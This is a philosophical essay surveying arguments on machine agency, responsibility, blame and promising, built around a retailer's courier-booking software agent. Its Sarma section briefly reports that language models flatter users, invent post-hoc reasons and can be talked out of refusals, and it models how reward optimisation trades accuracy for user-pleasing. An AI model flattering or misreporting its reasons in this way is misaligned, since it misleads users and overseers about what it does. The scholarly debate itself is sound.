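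Berislav Marušić defended the third premise, the most surprising one, in *Evidence and Agency* (2015). Suppose a smoker wants to promise her partner that she will quit, but she knows that nine out of ten people like her start again within a year. Her promise seems insincere if she doesn't believe that she will quit, but believing it seems to ignore the evidence. Marušić replies that quitting is up to her, so she may settle whether she will quit by asking whether to quit. If she has good reasons to quit and has taken account of how hard it will be, she may rationally believe that she will.

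An obvious objection is that belief is supposed to fit the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, few doubt that we can influence our beliefs indirectly, by looking for more evidence, but whether we can choose them as we choose actions is very controversial. The statistics also cover people who resolved to quit and had good reasons. If nine out of ten of them failed, the smoker's own resolve gives her no evidence that they didn't also have. She could promise only to try, although a partner who has heard "I'll try" before may reasonably want more.

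Marušić's view is more persuasive about a single choice than about a year of choices. The shipping manager can promise to book the safer courier, even if she usually books the cheaper one, because she can keep that promise in a minute. She can't promise a Friday delivery in the same way, because the courier makes the delivery. A retailer that ignored its record of late deliveries would mislead its customers.

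### Can a deliberating agent predict her own choice?

Decision theorists have a more technical version of the argument. Wolfgang Spohn proposed in 1977 that an adequate model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the options the agent is choosing between. Isaac Levi agreed, and used the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction.

One argument for their view concerns bets. Decision theorists often measure how probable a person thinks something is by the price she would pay for a bet on it. This works for horse races, but not for a choice that the bettor is about to make. On average, counting the penalty, the cheaper courier costs the retailer 100 dollars and the safer one 70. Suppose someone offers the manager a ticket that pays 100 dollars if she books the cheaper courier, and she treats the payout like any other saving. The payout would cover the cheaper courier's average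 cost, so she would pay up to 70 dollars for the ticket and then book that courier. She would pay up to 100 dollars for a similar ticket on the safer courier.

| Size of the payout | Most she would pay for a ticket on the cheaper courier | Most she would pay for a ticket on the safer courier | "Probabilities" these prices imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars | 70 | 100 | 0.70 and 1.00 |
| 10 dollars | 0 | 10 | 0 and 1.00 |

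The prices of the 100-dollar tickets imply probabilities that add up to 1.70 instead of 1, because each ticket changes the choice it is supposed to measure. The 10-dollar tickets are too small to change her choice, so the probabilities implied by their prices add up to 1. But those prices also imply that she is certain to book the safer courier. Levi argued, roughly, that an option someone is certain not to take is no longer an option for that person, so she has nothing left to decide.

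James Joyce replied in 2002 that bets are a bad instrument for measuring an agent's beliefs about her own choice. A hot thermometer gives a false reading in a small glass of water because it warms the water, but the water still had a temperature. He also denied that certainty about one's own choice removes the alternatives. If the manager is certain because she has decided, she could still make the opposite belief true by deciding differently. In later work, Joyce argued that a deliberating agent who regards herself as free need not match her beliefs about her choice to the evidence she had beforehand. This view resembles Marušić's claim but allows her to have probabilities for her own acts.

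Alan Hájek defended such probabilities in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). Denying them has awkward consequences. If p is the probability that the manager books the cheaper courier, the probability that the part is late is

0.10p + 0.02(1 − p).

With p at 0.3, the risk is 4.4%. If she has no value for p while she deliberates, she can say only that the risk is between 2% and 10%. Spohn could accept this, because she needs only the two lateness rates to choose a courier. But some decisions seem to require the agent to assign probabilities to her own acts. In a well-known puzzle, a man must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death, who is good at predicting people, is waiting in the city where he predicted the man would go. The more confident the man becomes that he will go to Aleppo, the better Damascus looks. Some decision theorists model his deliberation by letting the probabilities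 of his own acts change as he thinks.

Joyce and Hájek seem to have the stronger case, but formal models would still be possible if Spohn were right. He proposes a rule for building them, which excludes from the manager's decision model any probabilities of what she will choose. A colleague who wants to predict her booking can include those probabilities in another model. Deciding and predicting may therefore require separate models, but this does not show that no model can represent a decision.

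### Models of storms and models of obligations

Suppose the manager's own model identifies the safer courier as the better choice. She still has to book it, and if she has promised to, she is bound to book it in a way that her computer is not. This suggests a third argument, which borrows a comparison from the philosopher John Searle. In 1980 he observed that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, and he asked why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand. Applied to obligation, the argument is:

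1. A model of something need not have the effects of the thing it models.
2. A formal model of an obligation represents who owes what to whom.
3. Representing an obligation does not place anyone under it.
4. So the model leaves out what makes the obligation binding.

The first three steps are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Meteorologists don't consider a model of a storm incomplete just because it produces no actual rain. A model could likewise represent everything that makes an obligation binding, including the offer, the customer's acceptance and the authority of the courts, without binding anyone.

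A common reply to Searle is that some things survive simulation. A simulated calculator really adds, and a program that simulates a chess player can beat you. Obligation does not fit neatly with either the storm or the calculator, because whether words bind anyone depends on what people do with them. A blank contract on a lawyer's website binds nobody, but the same words bind the retailer once it has signed them, and an actor who speaks them on stage owes nothing afterwards. Geach pointed out that we can use the word "bad" in an "if" clause without condemning anything. Similarly, a modeller can write "the retailer owes the customer 1,000 dollars" without anyone undertaking to pay.

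A defender of the argument could say that the real gap is between "is" and "ought". The manager might read a perfect description of her society's rules, including everyone's expectation that she will keep her promise, and still wonder whether she should keep it. This is a serious problem in moral philosophy, but it applies equally to informal descriptions. A novel about a broken promise also leaves its readers free to break theirs. The argument therefore shows a difference between any description and what it describes, not a limit of formalisation in particular.

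### Seeing an agent from outside

Some philosophers, including Thomas Nagel, Christine Korsgaard and Akeel Bilgrami, hold that we can understand agency only from a practical standpoint, the one we take when we ask what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these dual standpoint theories. Critics object that the theories avoid the central question of how anyone controls her actions in a world where earlier events cause every movement. Dana Nelkin also argues that they commit us to contradictory beliefs about free will.

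Dennett offers an alternative, the intentional stance, in which we treat a system as a rational agent and predict that it will do what it ought to do, given its beliefs and goals. We can predict a chess program from its circuits or from its design, but it is usually easier to assume that it wants to win and work out its best move. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They would still miss something real if they didn't see that many other movements could have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market.

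This weakens the claim that predictors consider evidence while agents consider reasons. A colleague who predicts that the manager will book the safer courier because it saves 30 dollars has considered the same reasons as the manager. The two standpoints differ mainly in cases like the smoker's, where the agent has good reasons to do something she will probably fail to do. In such cases the agent's standpoint should not always take priority. In experiments that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed in 1977, people gave reasons for their behaviour that could not have been their actual reasons, though critics have found serious problems with the methods.

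The intentional stance is less helpful with excuses. It explains why an accident excuses Smith, because the blow served none of his aims. But self-defence can also excuse him, even though he then meant to hit the woman. Hart rejected the idea that every excuse shows the absence of a single psychological element. We therefore could not use a model of what Smith believed and wanted to decide which excuses to accept.

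Predicting behaviour may also be too weak a standard for agency. Donald Davidson described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement that would satisfy the desire, yet he did not let go intentionally. Davidson doubted that anyone could say in causal terms what is missing, and philosophers still disagree about the proposed solutions. But an observer can investigate whether the climber let go intentionally, for example by asking what he would have done if the man had been tied on. A climber who had decided to drop him would have reached for a knife, while a merely nervous one would not.

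Christian List makes a stronger claim than Dennett's in *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019). He argues that we should accept as real whatever our best scientific explanations require, and that explanations of human behaviour require agents with goals and options. He also explains how those options could be real even if physics is deterministic. Suppose two slightly different states of the manager's brain both count as "comparing the couriers", and one leads inevitably to the cheaper booking and the other to the safer one. The psychological state then has two possible futures even though each brain state has only one, much as stit logic leaves several histories open at a moment of choice.

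A critic will say that the second future appears only because the psychological description omits detail. List replies that the same is true of many respectable sciences, and that describing things at a higher level is not the same as being ignorant. His reply seems right about agency, though it doesn't settle whether the manager's options are open enough for blame. List has argued separately that consciousness involves first-personal facts that third-person science leaves out.

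On both views, an outside observer could in principle discover that a machine is an agent, but in practice it is easy to be fooled. In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) warn that unaided common sense is not equipped to detect agency in sophisticated AI, and that companies have reasons to build products that exploit this weakness. They also criticise philosophers who dismiss artificial agency as a category mistake, and recommend studying its aspects and degrees.

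### What the arguments imply for models and machines

Hart's argument implies that a formal definition of responsibility will need revision whenever people come to accept a new excuse, and that those people have to make the revision. It gives no reason to think that machines cannot be responsible, because a judge could excuse a machine as readily as a person if it had done something that needed excusing.

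The storm argument bears on neither question. Storing a record that it owes the customer 1,000 dollars does not put the retailer's agent in debt, any more than keeping a ledger puts a clerk in debt. This leaves open whether the agent could owe the money for some other reason.

The difference between deciding and predicting matters most for machines. An engineer could ask the retailer's agent to predict which courier it will book, then let it make the booking. If it predicts the safer courier but books the cheaper one, the engineer can treat the prediction as the mistake, like an error in the detective's record, and retrain the agent to predict better. If a person decided on the safer courier but booked the cheaper one, the mistake would be in the booking. To show that the agent had also made a decision, the engineer would need evidence that it treated the booking as the mistake to correct.

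## Arguments over whether a machine can be responsible and answer to others

Being able to notice and correct a wrong courier booking would not be enough to make an agent responsible for a part that arrived late. A dog can drop the wrong stick and go back for the right one, but nobody expects it to apologise. Some philosophers argue that a responsible agent also needs certain capacities, such as the ability to judge right and wrong. Others look at the agent's relationship with the people it affects, and ask whether it can understand and respond to their complaints.

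### Companies as a precedent

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit set three conditions for holding an agent responsible for a choice:

1. The choice is normatively significant, meaning that the agent could do something good or bad, or right or wrong.
2. The agent has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge its options in those terms.
3. The agent has the control it needs to choose between them.

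The courier booking meets the first condition, because a promise to the customer depended on it. It arguably meets the third, because the agent could have booked either courier. It is harder to tell whether it meets the second, because a language model can write a sensible paragraph about why retailers should keep their promises even if that paragraph has nothing to do with how it books couriers.

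In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List restates the conditions as moral agency, knowledge and control, and adds that a moral agent must be able to respond appropriately to its own judgements. If the retailer's agent judged the cheaper courier to be the wrong choice but booked it anyway, it might resemble a weak-willed person, but it would fail this last requirement if its judgements never affected its bookings. List assumes that the three conditions, perhaps with some adjustment, are enough for responsibility.

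His case for applying them to AI goes through companies:

1. Some organisations are agents in their own right, because our best social science cannot explain what firms and states do without ascribing goals and beliefs to them.
2. Some of these organisations meet the three conditions. They have compliance departments and ethics committees that judge what is permissible, and they act on those judgements.
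3. Whether an agent runs on people or on electronics makes no difference in principle to whether it can meet the conditions.
4. So an AI system could meet them too.

The sinking of the passenger ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987 shows why people might want to hold a company responsible. Almost two hundred people died, and an inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company. Yet the courts did not find any individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List thinks that holding the company itself responsible might have closed this gap in responsibility. He adds that wanting to close such a gap is never enough to make something responsible, since a hurricane is not responsible for the damage it does even if no person is.

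Pettit calls an organisation "conversable" if we can challenge what it does by giving it reasons. For example, a retailer is conversable when a customer's letter about a late part leads it to change its courier policy because she was right. But this usually happens because somebody at the retailer reads the letter and sees her point. List concedes in a note that a company's conversability may derive from that of its members, and that an AI system would need some other mechanism. He replies that different mechanisms can produce the same property. This is true of many properties, but his opponents dispute that it is true of conversability.

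Suppose the retailer replaces its complaints clerk, then its compliance officer and finally its directors with software, and good complaints still change its policies. On List's view, the retailer is as conversable as ever. A sceptic will say that at some point it became a machine for processing complaints. We can't settle this by looking at real companies, because all the ones we hold responsible have people in them. But they do show that a responsible agent doesn't need a single body or brain, which answers the crudest objections to machine responsibility.

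List does not claim that existing AI systems meet his conditions. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or else their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible.

### A limited kind of blame

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, go further and argue that some present or near-future systems can deserve one kind of blame. They compare two taxi drivers. Travis, a human who cares only about profit, finds a man lying in a narrow lane one night. He can't drive round him, stopping would take time, and nobody is watching, so Travis runs him over. Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the same goal and information, does the same. The comparison raises the question of why Tesber isn't ruthless if Travis is.

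They have in mind attributability blame, which consists of a negative moral evaluation of the agent together with disapproval. It does not include resentment or any other form of anger, and it does not imply that Tesber deserves punishment or owes anyone a justification. The dead man's family could call the taxi ruthless, but they would not be entitled to an explanation from it.

The argument relies on a theory from Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* (2014):

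1. An agent is blameworthy for an act if the act happened because the agent lacked an intrinsic desire for something right or good. (An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake.)
2. AI systems can have intrinsic desires.
3. Tesber wants only profit and has no desire to avoid killing people.
4. Tesber ran the man over because it lacked that desire.
5. So Tesber is blameworthy.

Two accounts of desire make the second premise plausible. Many philosophers think that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever seems likely to bring it about, and Tesber has that disposition towards profit. Arpaly and Schroeder themselves identify intrinsic desires with states of a system that learns from rewards, and many AI systems learn this way. Only a theory that ties desire to feelings of pleasure gives much reason for doubt. Altehenger and colleagues point out that, even then,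 nobody has established which physical or functional properties feelings depend on.

The fourth premise needs more defence, because most absences explain nothing. A lack of rain can explain why crops failed, but the fact that aliens didn't make every creature immortal can't. Altehenger and colleagues therefore count an absence as an explanation only if the missing thing could easily have been present. Engineers could easily have given Tesber a desire to avoid killing people, and it would then have stopped. A dog or a toddler could not easily have acquired such a sophisticated desire, so on this account they are not to blame for lacking it.

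This makes blame depend on how easily engineers could have built the machine differently, which has odd results. A heating controller that learns by trial and error to cut fuel bills might let an elderly tenant get dangerously cold. Its engineers could easily have rewarded it for keeping her warm as well, so the controller seems blameworthy. Altehenger and colleagues might accept this, since they say it would not be very troubling if even toddlers turned out to be blameworthy in their sense. But then calling a system "ruthless" means little more than that its goals leave people out, which an engineer could report as a design fault.

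Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that robots can never be responsible, because engineers choose their goals, much as a manipulator might implant goals in a person. Altehenger and colleagues answer that a ruthless man would still be ruthless if evil neuroscientists had made him so, though this history might make it unfair to sanction him. This is a good reply for the kind of blame they defend, but it doesn't help anyone who hopes to hold machines accountable, because accountability involves sanctions and repair.

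### Whether moral agency needs feeling

In *Moral Zombies* (2021), Carissa Véliz denies that algorithms can be moral agents at all. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Véliz thinks that algorithms resemble such beings, and argues roughly as follows:

1. A morally responsible agent must understand what it does to others.
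2. Nobody can understand what it is to inflict pain without having felt pain.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. So algorithms are not morally responsible.

She says that, for a system without feelings, values can only be items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their weights.

The second premise is plausible for cruelty but less so for a late delivery, where the customer may have suffered no pain and is complaining that somebody broke a promise. Véliz could rely instead on the broader claim that a being without feelings cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons of any kind. That claim would cover promises too, but companies are as difficult for it as they were for Jonas's view of what is at stake for living things, unless the feelings of the people in a company count.

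List thinks a conscious machine might have a claim to moral consideration from us, but he does not require consciousness for responsibility. A being can clearly be conscious without being responsible, since dogs feel pain and are not responsible for what they do. If engineers built a machine that suffered, they would have a reason to treat it well, but they would still have to find out whether it could judge its own conduct.

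### Whether an optimiser can be bound

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, rejects machine responsibility without appealing to consciousness. The target is language models that developers train by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the scores come from a second model that has learned to predict how people rank the first model's outputs. The argument comes to this:

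1. A norm governs a system only if the system treats some limits as non-negotiable, and can stop when it is about to cross one even if going on has the highest expected value.
2. Training of this kind compresses accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into one score, and the system always pursues the highest score.
3. So the system will cross any limit if it gains enough elsewhere, and it never truly stops.
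4. So no norm governs it, and it can bear no responsibility.

Sarma contrasts an autopilot with a human pilot in a storm. If the instruments contradict one another, the autopilot keeps calculating the best course from meaningless readings. The pilot stops relying on them because it would be wrong to continue, and does so without weighing the value of stopping against that of continuing.

The third claim does not follow directly from the second. In Sarma's illustration, a system gets 100 points for accuracy and 10 for pleasing the user, and it will sacrifice accuracy for 101 points' worth of user satisfaction. It will do so only if satisfaction can earn that many points. If satisfaction is capped at 10, an accurate answer that annoys the user still outscores a false one that pleases them, by 100 to 10. A single score can therefore give one value strict priority over another, provided that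 the points for the lesser value are capped low enough.

Uncertainty brings some of the trade-off back. Suppose the system can give a blunt answer that is certainly accurate, for 100 points, or a pleasing answer that is accurate with probability p, for an average of 100p + 10 points. It will choose the pleasing answer whenever p is above 0.9.

| Points for accuracy | Points for pleasing the user | Risk of inaccuracy at which the system stops trying to please |
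|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |

The system will accept some small risk of error to please, no matter how many points accuracy earns. But honest people accept such risks all the time. A witness who refused to say anything with a 0.1% chance of being false would say very little.

Designers can also remove the trade-off, for example by making the system discard every answer that is less than 99% likely to be accurate, however pleasing, and then choose the most pleasing of the rest. Sarma dismisses such constraints as management from outside, and says that a constrained optimiser avoids the items on a list, whereas an agent that responds to norms recognises the principle behind them. That may well be true of today's filters, but the objection is about understanding, and would apply equally to a system that never traded one value for another.

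Training also differs from use. Once training ends, a language model produces text from its weights, and ordinarily nothing calculates a reward for each reply. Sarma uses a similar distinction to exempt humans from the argument. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but the mechanisms it produced follow their own logic and do not calculate reproductive success as they run. Training might likewise produce a network that refuses certain requests without weighing anything against the refusal. Users can often talk current models out of their refusals, and Sarma reasonably treats this as a sign that they have no firm boundary. But this is evidence about particular models, and the paper claims to have proved something about all of them.

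Moreover, even a system that trades everything off can be bound in one sense. A retailer that delivers late whenever the penalty is cheaper than a better courier still owes its customers what it promised. Sarma's argument shows at most that such a system cannot *treat itself* as bound. That is a serious failing in a business partner, but people can have it too. A strict utilitarian believes that any rule should be broken if doing so produces enough happiness. She may be wrong about ethics, but nobody would conclude that she can't be responsible for what she does.

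Sarma would say that the utilitarian has the capacity to stop and chooses not to use it. But according to Sarma, no outside observation can prove that a system has this capacity, although its failures can show that the capacity is missing. Sarma cites language models' failures, saying that they flatter users, invent reasons for conclusions they reached in other ways, and carry on without evidence. People do all of these things too, but Sarma counts them as lapses in people and as mathematical necessities in machines, which assumes the difference that the failures were supposed to show.

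Companies raise a further problem for the argument from optimisation. Sarma allows that an institution could be an agent, but List remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested maximiser better than any human does. Suppose the retailer pursues profit but has a compliance officer who can halt any sale. If she counts as part of the retailer, it is hard to see why a filter that can halt any output should not count as part of an AI system. Sarma could answer that the officer understands the rules she enforces, but that answer would again rely on understanding rather than on the argument from optimisation.

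Sarma also infers that because machines can bear no responsibility, designers, deployers and operators bear all of it. This inference needs a further premise, because some harms may be nobody's fault.

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, treats agency as a matter of degree, whereas Sarma draws a sharp line between agents and instruments. Chai and Railton describe agency as a profile of seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, assigning expected values to actions, deciding, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef ranks low on this profile, as does a robotic vacuum cleaner. Chai and Railton list the ability to regulate oneself by norms separately, with emotion and an understanding of other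 minds, as a mark of more sophisticated agents.

On this view, the retailer's agent could be excellent at planning but poor at regulating itself by norms, and its self-regulation could improve in small steps. This fits how children gradually learn to keep promises. It leaves open how much of this capacity is enough for responsibility, but nobody has a precise answer for children either.

### Being open to other people's judgement

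The accounts so far treat responsibility as something an examiner could test for. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), Peter Strawson started instead from how people react to one another. If a man treads on your hand, the pain may be the same whether he slipped while trying to help you or didn't care that you were there, but you have reason to resent him only if he didn't care. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings reactive attitudes, because they respond to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show us.

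Pleas against resentment work in two ways. "He slipped" shows that the man meant no harm this time, but leaves him open to resentment on other occasions. "He's only a small child" sets resentment and similar attitudes aside more generally. We then take what Strawson called the objective attitude, and see the person as someone to manage, treat or train. Engineers take this attitude to the retailer's agent whenever they retrain it after a bad booking. A customer's anger at the agent doesn't show that the agent is open to blame, since people also get angry with cars that won't start.

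Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) explains what is missing in the case of the car. If someone is standing on your foot, you could tell him that your pain is bad and that he is well placed to end it. This gives him the same reason he would have for relieving anyone's pain. Or you could demand that he get off, on your authority over your own foot. Darwall calls the second kind of reason second-personal, because it depends on one person's standing to make a claim on another. Such a demand assumes that he can recognise your authority and hold himself to what you ask. He has not accepted your claim if he moves only because he fears that you will hit him.

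When engineers turn a customer's complaint into a low score for the agent, the complaint changes how the agent behaves, but a threat can change behaviour too. On Darwall's account, the agent would be open to the customer's demand only if it could accept that she was entitled to make it.

Answerability in Shoemaker's sense requires only that an agent can give the reasons on which it acted. A language model can nearly always state some reasons when asked. But its reply counts as an answer only if those reasons actually led to the booking, and the model might have composed them afterwards because they sounded plausible.

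### The vulnerability gap

Experiments reviewed by Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people also make up reasons after the event. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) add research suggesting that hunger, stereotypes and unnoticed cues affect our decisions, though they acknowledge that scientists dispute whether many such findings can be replicated. But if the findings are even roughly right, gaps in knowledge and control are a poor explanation of what is special about machines, because ordinary people have such gaps and we still hold them responsible.

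Vallor and Vierkant draw on Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer to explain why we may hold people responsible. On this view, being responsible is a skill that people have to keep up, like mountain biking, rather than a fixed trait like lactose intolerance. Other people's reactions help us maintain it. A friend's indignation over a broken promise can make someone more careful with the next one, even if he never fully understood why he broke the first. Blame works this way only on those who are vulnerable to it, in that they can feel shame or lose the trust of people they depend on.

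Two medical cases show how this vulnerability can be absent. In one, a clinician gives her patient a wrong diagnosis, which leads to a permanent disability. Even with hindsight, she cannot say why she missed the right one. In the other, a patient uploads test results to an autonomous system and receives a wrong diagnosis with the same effect. The medical professional behind the system never meets patients. He works on a team with engineers and data scientists, and checks samples of the system's results.

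The clinician knows that she must answer to her patient, even if her answer is that she took every reasonable care. Her reputation and confidence are at stake, and the patient's distress may lead her to consult colleagues more often. In the second case the software feels nothing, and nobody on the team clearly has a duty to face this particular patient. Vallor and Vierkant call this a vulnerability gap, which exists when nobody in a relationship of trust with the injured person is exposed to that person's response.

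They add a variation to show that ignorance is not the problem. Suppose a single medic invented, built and deployed the diagnostic system, and personally gives the patient its results. He may be as puzzled by the error as anyone on the team would be, but he is plainly the one who must answer for it.

This variation proves less than they suggest, because it changes more than the medic's exposure to the patient. He also decided how to build the system, how thoroughly to test it and whether to use it, and no single member of the team controlled all of that. Someone who thinks responsibility depends on control can explain the verdict equally well. A better test would be a doctor who had no say in buying the system but has to tell patients its results. Vallor and Vierkant describe a similar case, an airline desk clerk. Stranded passengers can shout at him and hurt his feelings, but an automated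 system makes the decisions, and he can neither explain nor change them. Both he and the passengers know it is unfair to blame him.

Exposure without power therefore doesn't help the person who was harmed. To close the gap, a hospital would have to give each patient a named doctor who could overrule the system, order new tests and have the software withdrawn. That doctor would have much of the control that the traditional accounts require. Vulnerability seems to add something real to those accounts, but it can't replace them.

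It is also doubtful that an individual must be vulnerable to be responsible. A rich surgeon on the eve of retirement may not care what his last patient thinks of him, but he still owes her an answer if he operates carelessly. Vallor and Vierkant could reply that he remains capable of shame even if he feels none, or that their claim is about the whole practice of holding people responsible, which would lose its effect if everyone were like him. The second reply is stronger. It suggests that a few invulnerable agents would do the practice little harm, but that it might lose its effect if machines took over most of the decisions people complain about.

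Vallor and Vierkant admit that the problem is older than AI, because large companies and bureaucracies already divide decisions among so many people that nobody has to face the people affected. They argue that AI makes this worse by breaking up even the acts of individuals. An artist who copied a colleague's painting would blush if someone found out, but Vallor and Vierkant report that people who generate images with AI tools often seem indifferent when critics accuse the tools of copying, as if it had nothing to do with them.

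### Machines that give an account of themselves

Daniel Tigard is more hopeful about machines. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he points out that we already hold people accountable for the unpredictable behaviour of others who are not responsible, as when we hold owners accountable for their dogs' bites. He adds that we can demand that machines do better in future. In a second paper from the same year, he proposes building systems that can explain to people why things happen to them.

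Readers disagree about how much Tigard claims. Vallor and Vierkant take him to concede that a machine cannot answer for itself as a moral agent, while Altehenger and colleagues read him as arguing that AI systems can be blameworthy in the answerability sense. The weaker claim is easier to accept, because telling the customer why her part is late is useful even if the system isn't answerable for anything. Vallor and Vierkant also see value in such a system, but they object that an exchange of information leaves out the emotions that make people change.

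Dane Gogoshin thinks a machine can be responsible without emotions. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (2021), she argues that a machine is a responsible agent, and a member of the moral community, if it can reliably behave according to moral norms. Engineers have ways to produce such behaviour, so on her view they could build responsible machines.

Vallor and Vierkant reply that responsibility practices aim to develop moral agents, and that better behaviour alone does not show that they have succeeded. We can steer an asteroid away from the Earth without making it responsible. The comparison is a little unfair, because an asteroid cannot adjust to new situations as a well-trained robot might. But Gogoshin's standard has another weakness. Reliability describes what an agent does when things go well, and we need the idea of responsibility most when they go badly. If the retailer's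 agent keeps 99 promises out of 100, the customer whose promise it broke will want to know what it owes her, and she cannot work that out from its record with the other 99. Gogoshin could say that the point of blaming anyone is to improve later deliveries. In that case the customer's complaint would be useful feedback, and she would be owed nothing more.

Computer scientists have begun to design machines for the moment when something has gone wrong. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, want software agents that can both give accounts of their conduct and demand accounts from others, including people. They found no settled definition to build on, and cite a review of 217 articles on charities and similar organisations that counted 113 different conceptions of accountability. Most accounts agree, however, that one party must explain its conduct to another, and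 Cranefield and Oren adopt a common division of the process into three phases:

- **Information:** The agent reports what it did.
- **Debate:** The other party asks questions, and the agent explains or defends its conduct.
- **Judgement:** The other party reaches a verdict and may impose a sanction or order a remedy.

An accountable agent also has to choose plans that it will be able to defend, and decide beforehand which records to keep in case somebody asks for an account. Earlier designs could already compile an account from a sequence of recorded events. Cranefield and Oren also want the debate phase, because agents from different organisations may have different goals and follow different norms.

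Their main example is an earthquake relief operation with robots from several countries. A supply robot changes its route to make way for a casualty rescue, meets an uncharted obstacle and arrives hours late, by which time wounded people are much worse. The human operator asks why it did not request a new aerial map. The robot answers that its norms allow a special mapping mission only if the latest map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour for earthquakes, tells the mapping drones to postpone maintenance so they can fly more often, and sends a large drone with the supplies.

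A few days later several mapping drones break down. The operator's supervisor investigates and finds that the operator postponed the maintenance without asking a technician what would happen. A new norm requires operators to ask first.

This convincingly shows how accounts can improve a system. The robot's answer was better than most human excuses because it identified the exact rule that caused the delay, and the operator could change that rule for every robot at once. In Shoemaker's terms, the robot gave the reason on which it acted, if its log was accurate. It also helped provide one of the remedies that Cranefield and Oren discuss, a guarantee that the same thing will not happen again. Compensation would require money, and a sanction would work only on a robot that treated it as something to avoid.

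The robot could follow the new limit without accepting that anybody had a claim against it, and it would have followed the limit in the same way if the operator had typed in the wrong number. The operator could see that the supervisor's criticism was justified and be ashamed of having ignored the technicians. The wounded people, who had the strongest complaint, took no part in either conversation. If one of them asked why the supplies were so late, the robot could report its route and the age of its map, but the apology would have to come from the operator.

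## Whether a machine can promise or assert

Philosophers call apologies, promises, statements and orders speech acts because people do something by saying them. A person who apologises, for example, admits that she wronged someone. If a shipping manager writes "your part will arrive by Friday", the customer can hold her to it. When the retailer's software agent sends the same sentence, it is less clear that the customer can hold anyone to it.

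### Winograd and Flores against McCarthy

Winograd and Flores wrote in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986) that a computer "can never enter into a commitment", although it can convey the commitments of its designers. On this view, an artificial agent is like a letter, which can bind only the person who signed it.

*Creativity And Commitment*, a set of course notes, collects the passages in which Winograd and Flores give their reasons. One reason is that a programmer has to decide in advance which objects, properties and relations a program will deal with, and the program cannot take account of anything else. They describe DOCTOR, a program that imitated a therapist by fitting each sentence into stored patterns. If a user typed "I am swallowing poison", it would ask how long the user had been swallowing poison. Winograd and Flores thought that understanding involves a commitment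 to carry on a dialogue in which new distinctions can emerge, and that a program with a fixed set of distinctions cannot do this. Learning would not help if it only adjusted numerical weights inside a structure that the programmer had fixed.

Winograd and Flores's other reason, a social one, is that we treat people as responsible beings who can commit themselves and answer for what follows. They held that even the ability to say something true comes from this potential for commitment.

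The computer scientist John McCarthy, who had spent decades trying to give machines common sense through logic, replied the same year. McCarthy (1986), in *Winograd's vagueness*, complained that an essay by Winograd left out the book's attack on the rationalist approach, which McCarthy would otherwise have answered. He admitted that some of the book's examples caused trouble for existing formal methods. In *The rationalist approach to AI*, McCarthy (1986) argued that we may ascribe beliefs and goals to a machine piecemeal, wherever this helps us understand it, even if it lacks the full set of human mental properties.

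McCarthy also denied that a programmer has to foresee every case. A man accused of offering 5,000 dollars to the Commissioner of Motor Vehicles might argue that the recipient was not a public official, because the governor never signed the commission. An engineer can enter the law against bribery in a database without anticipating this defence, if the program assumes that the law is unambiguous until an ambiguity is found. McCarthy called his critics "among the last holdouts for a geocentric point of view", because they treated intelligence as something only humans have.

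The argument from blindness applies poorly to today's language models. Nobody gave them a list of permitted objects and properties, and almost any of them would answer the message about poison by urging the writer to get help. But McCarthy did not address the claim about commitment, and his piecemeal method does not obviously extend to it. We can ascribe a belief to a chess program because doing so helps us predict its moves. A promise also gives another person a claim on whoever made it, and she doesn't acquire that claim just because somebody finds it useful to describe a machine as promising.

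### Keeping score

Robert Brandom's philosophy of language explains why even a plain statement should involve a commitment. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) gives the example of a person who says that something is made entirely of copper. She commits herself to the claims that it conducts electricity and is not aluminium, and to giving reasons for her statement if anyone challenges it. Other people keep track of what each speaker is committed to and entitled to say, which Brandom called deontic scorekeeping ("deontic" means concerning duties and permissions). The commitments also extend to conduct. A two-year-old who says that the house is on fire, but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and run, has not grasped what the words mean.

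Suppose a human clerk tells the customer that her part will arrive by Friday. In her score, he is also committed to the part being available, and she can challenge him if he mentions that the warehouse is shut until Monday. She may repeat the date to her boss and, if asked for reasons, refer her boss to the clerk. If the part doesn't come, she will trust the clerk's next forecast less.

When the customer keeps this score, she attributes a commitment to the clerk, who undertakes it by binding himself. Attributing and undertaking usually go together, but if a prankster phones her pretending to be the clerk, she attributes to the clerk a promise he never made. A speaker can't determine the score alone either. In one of Brandom's examples, a man who thinks he is a good chess player has that status only if people whose judgement of chess he recognises also recognise him as a good player.

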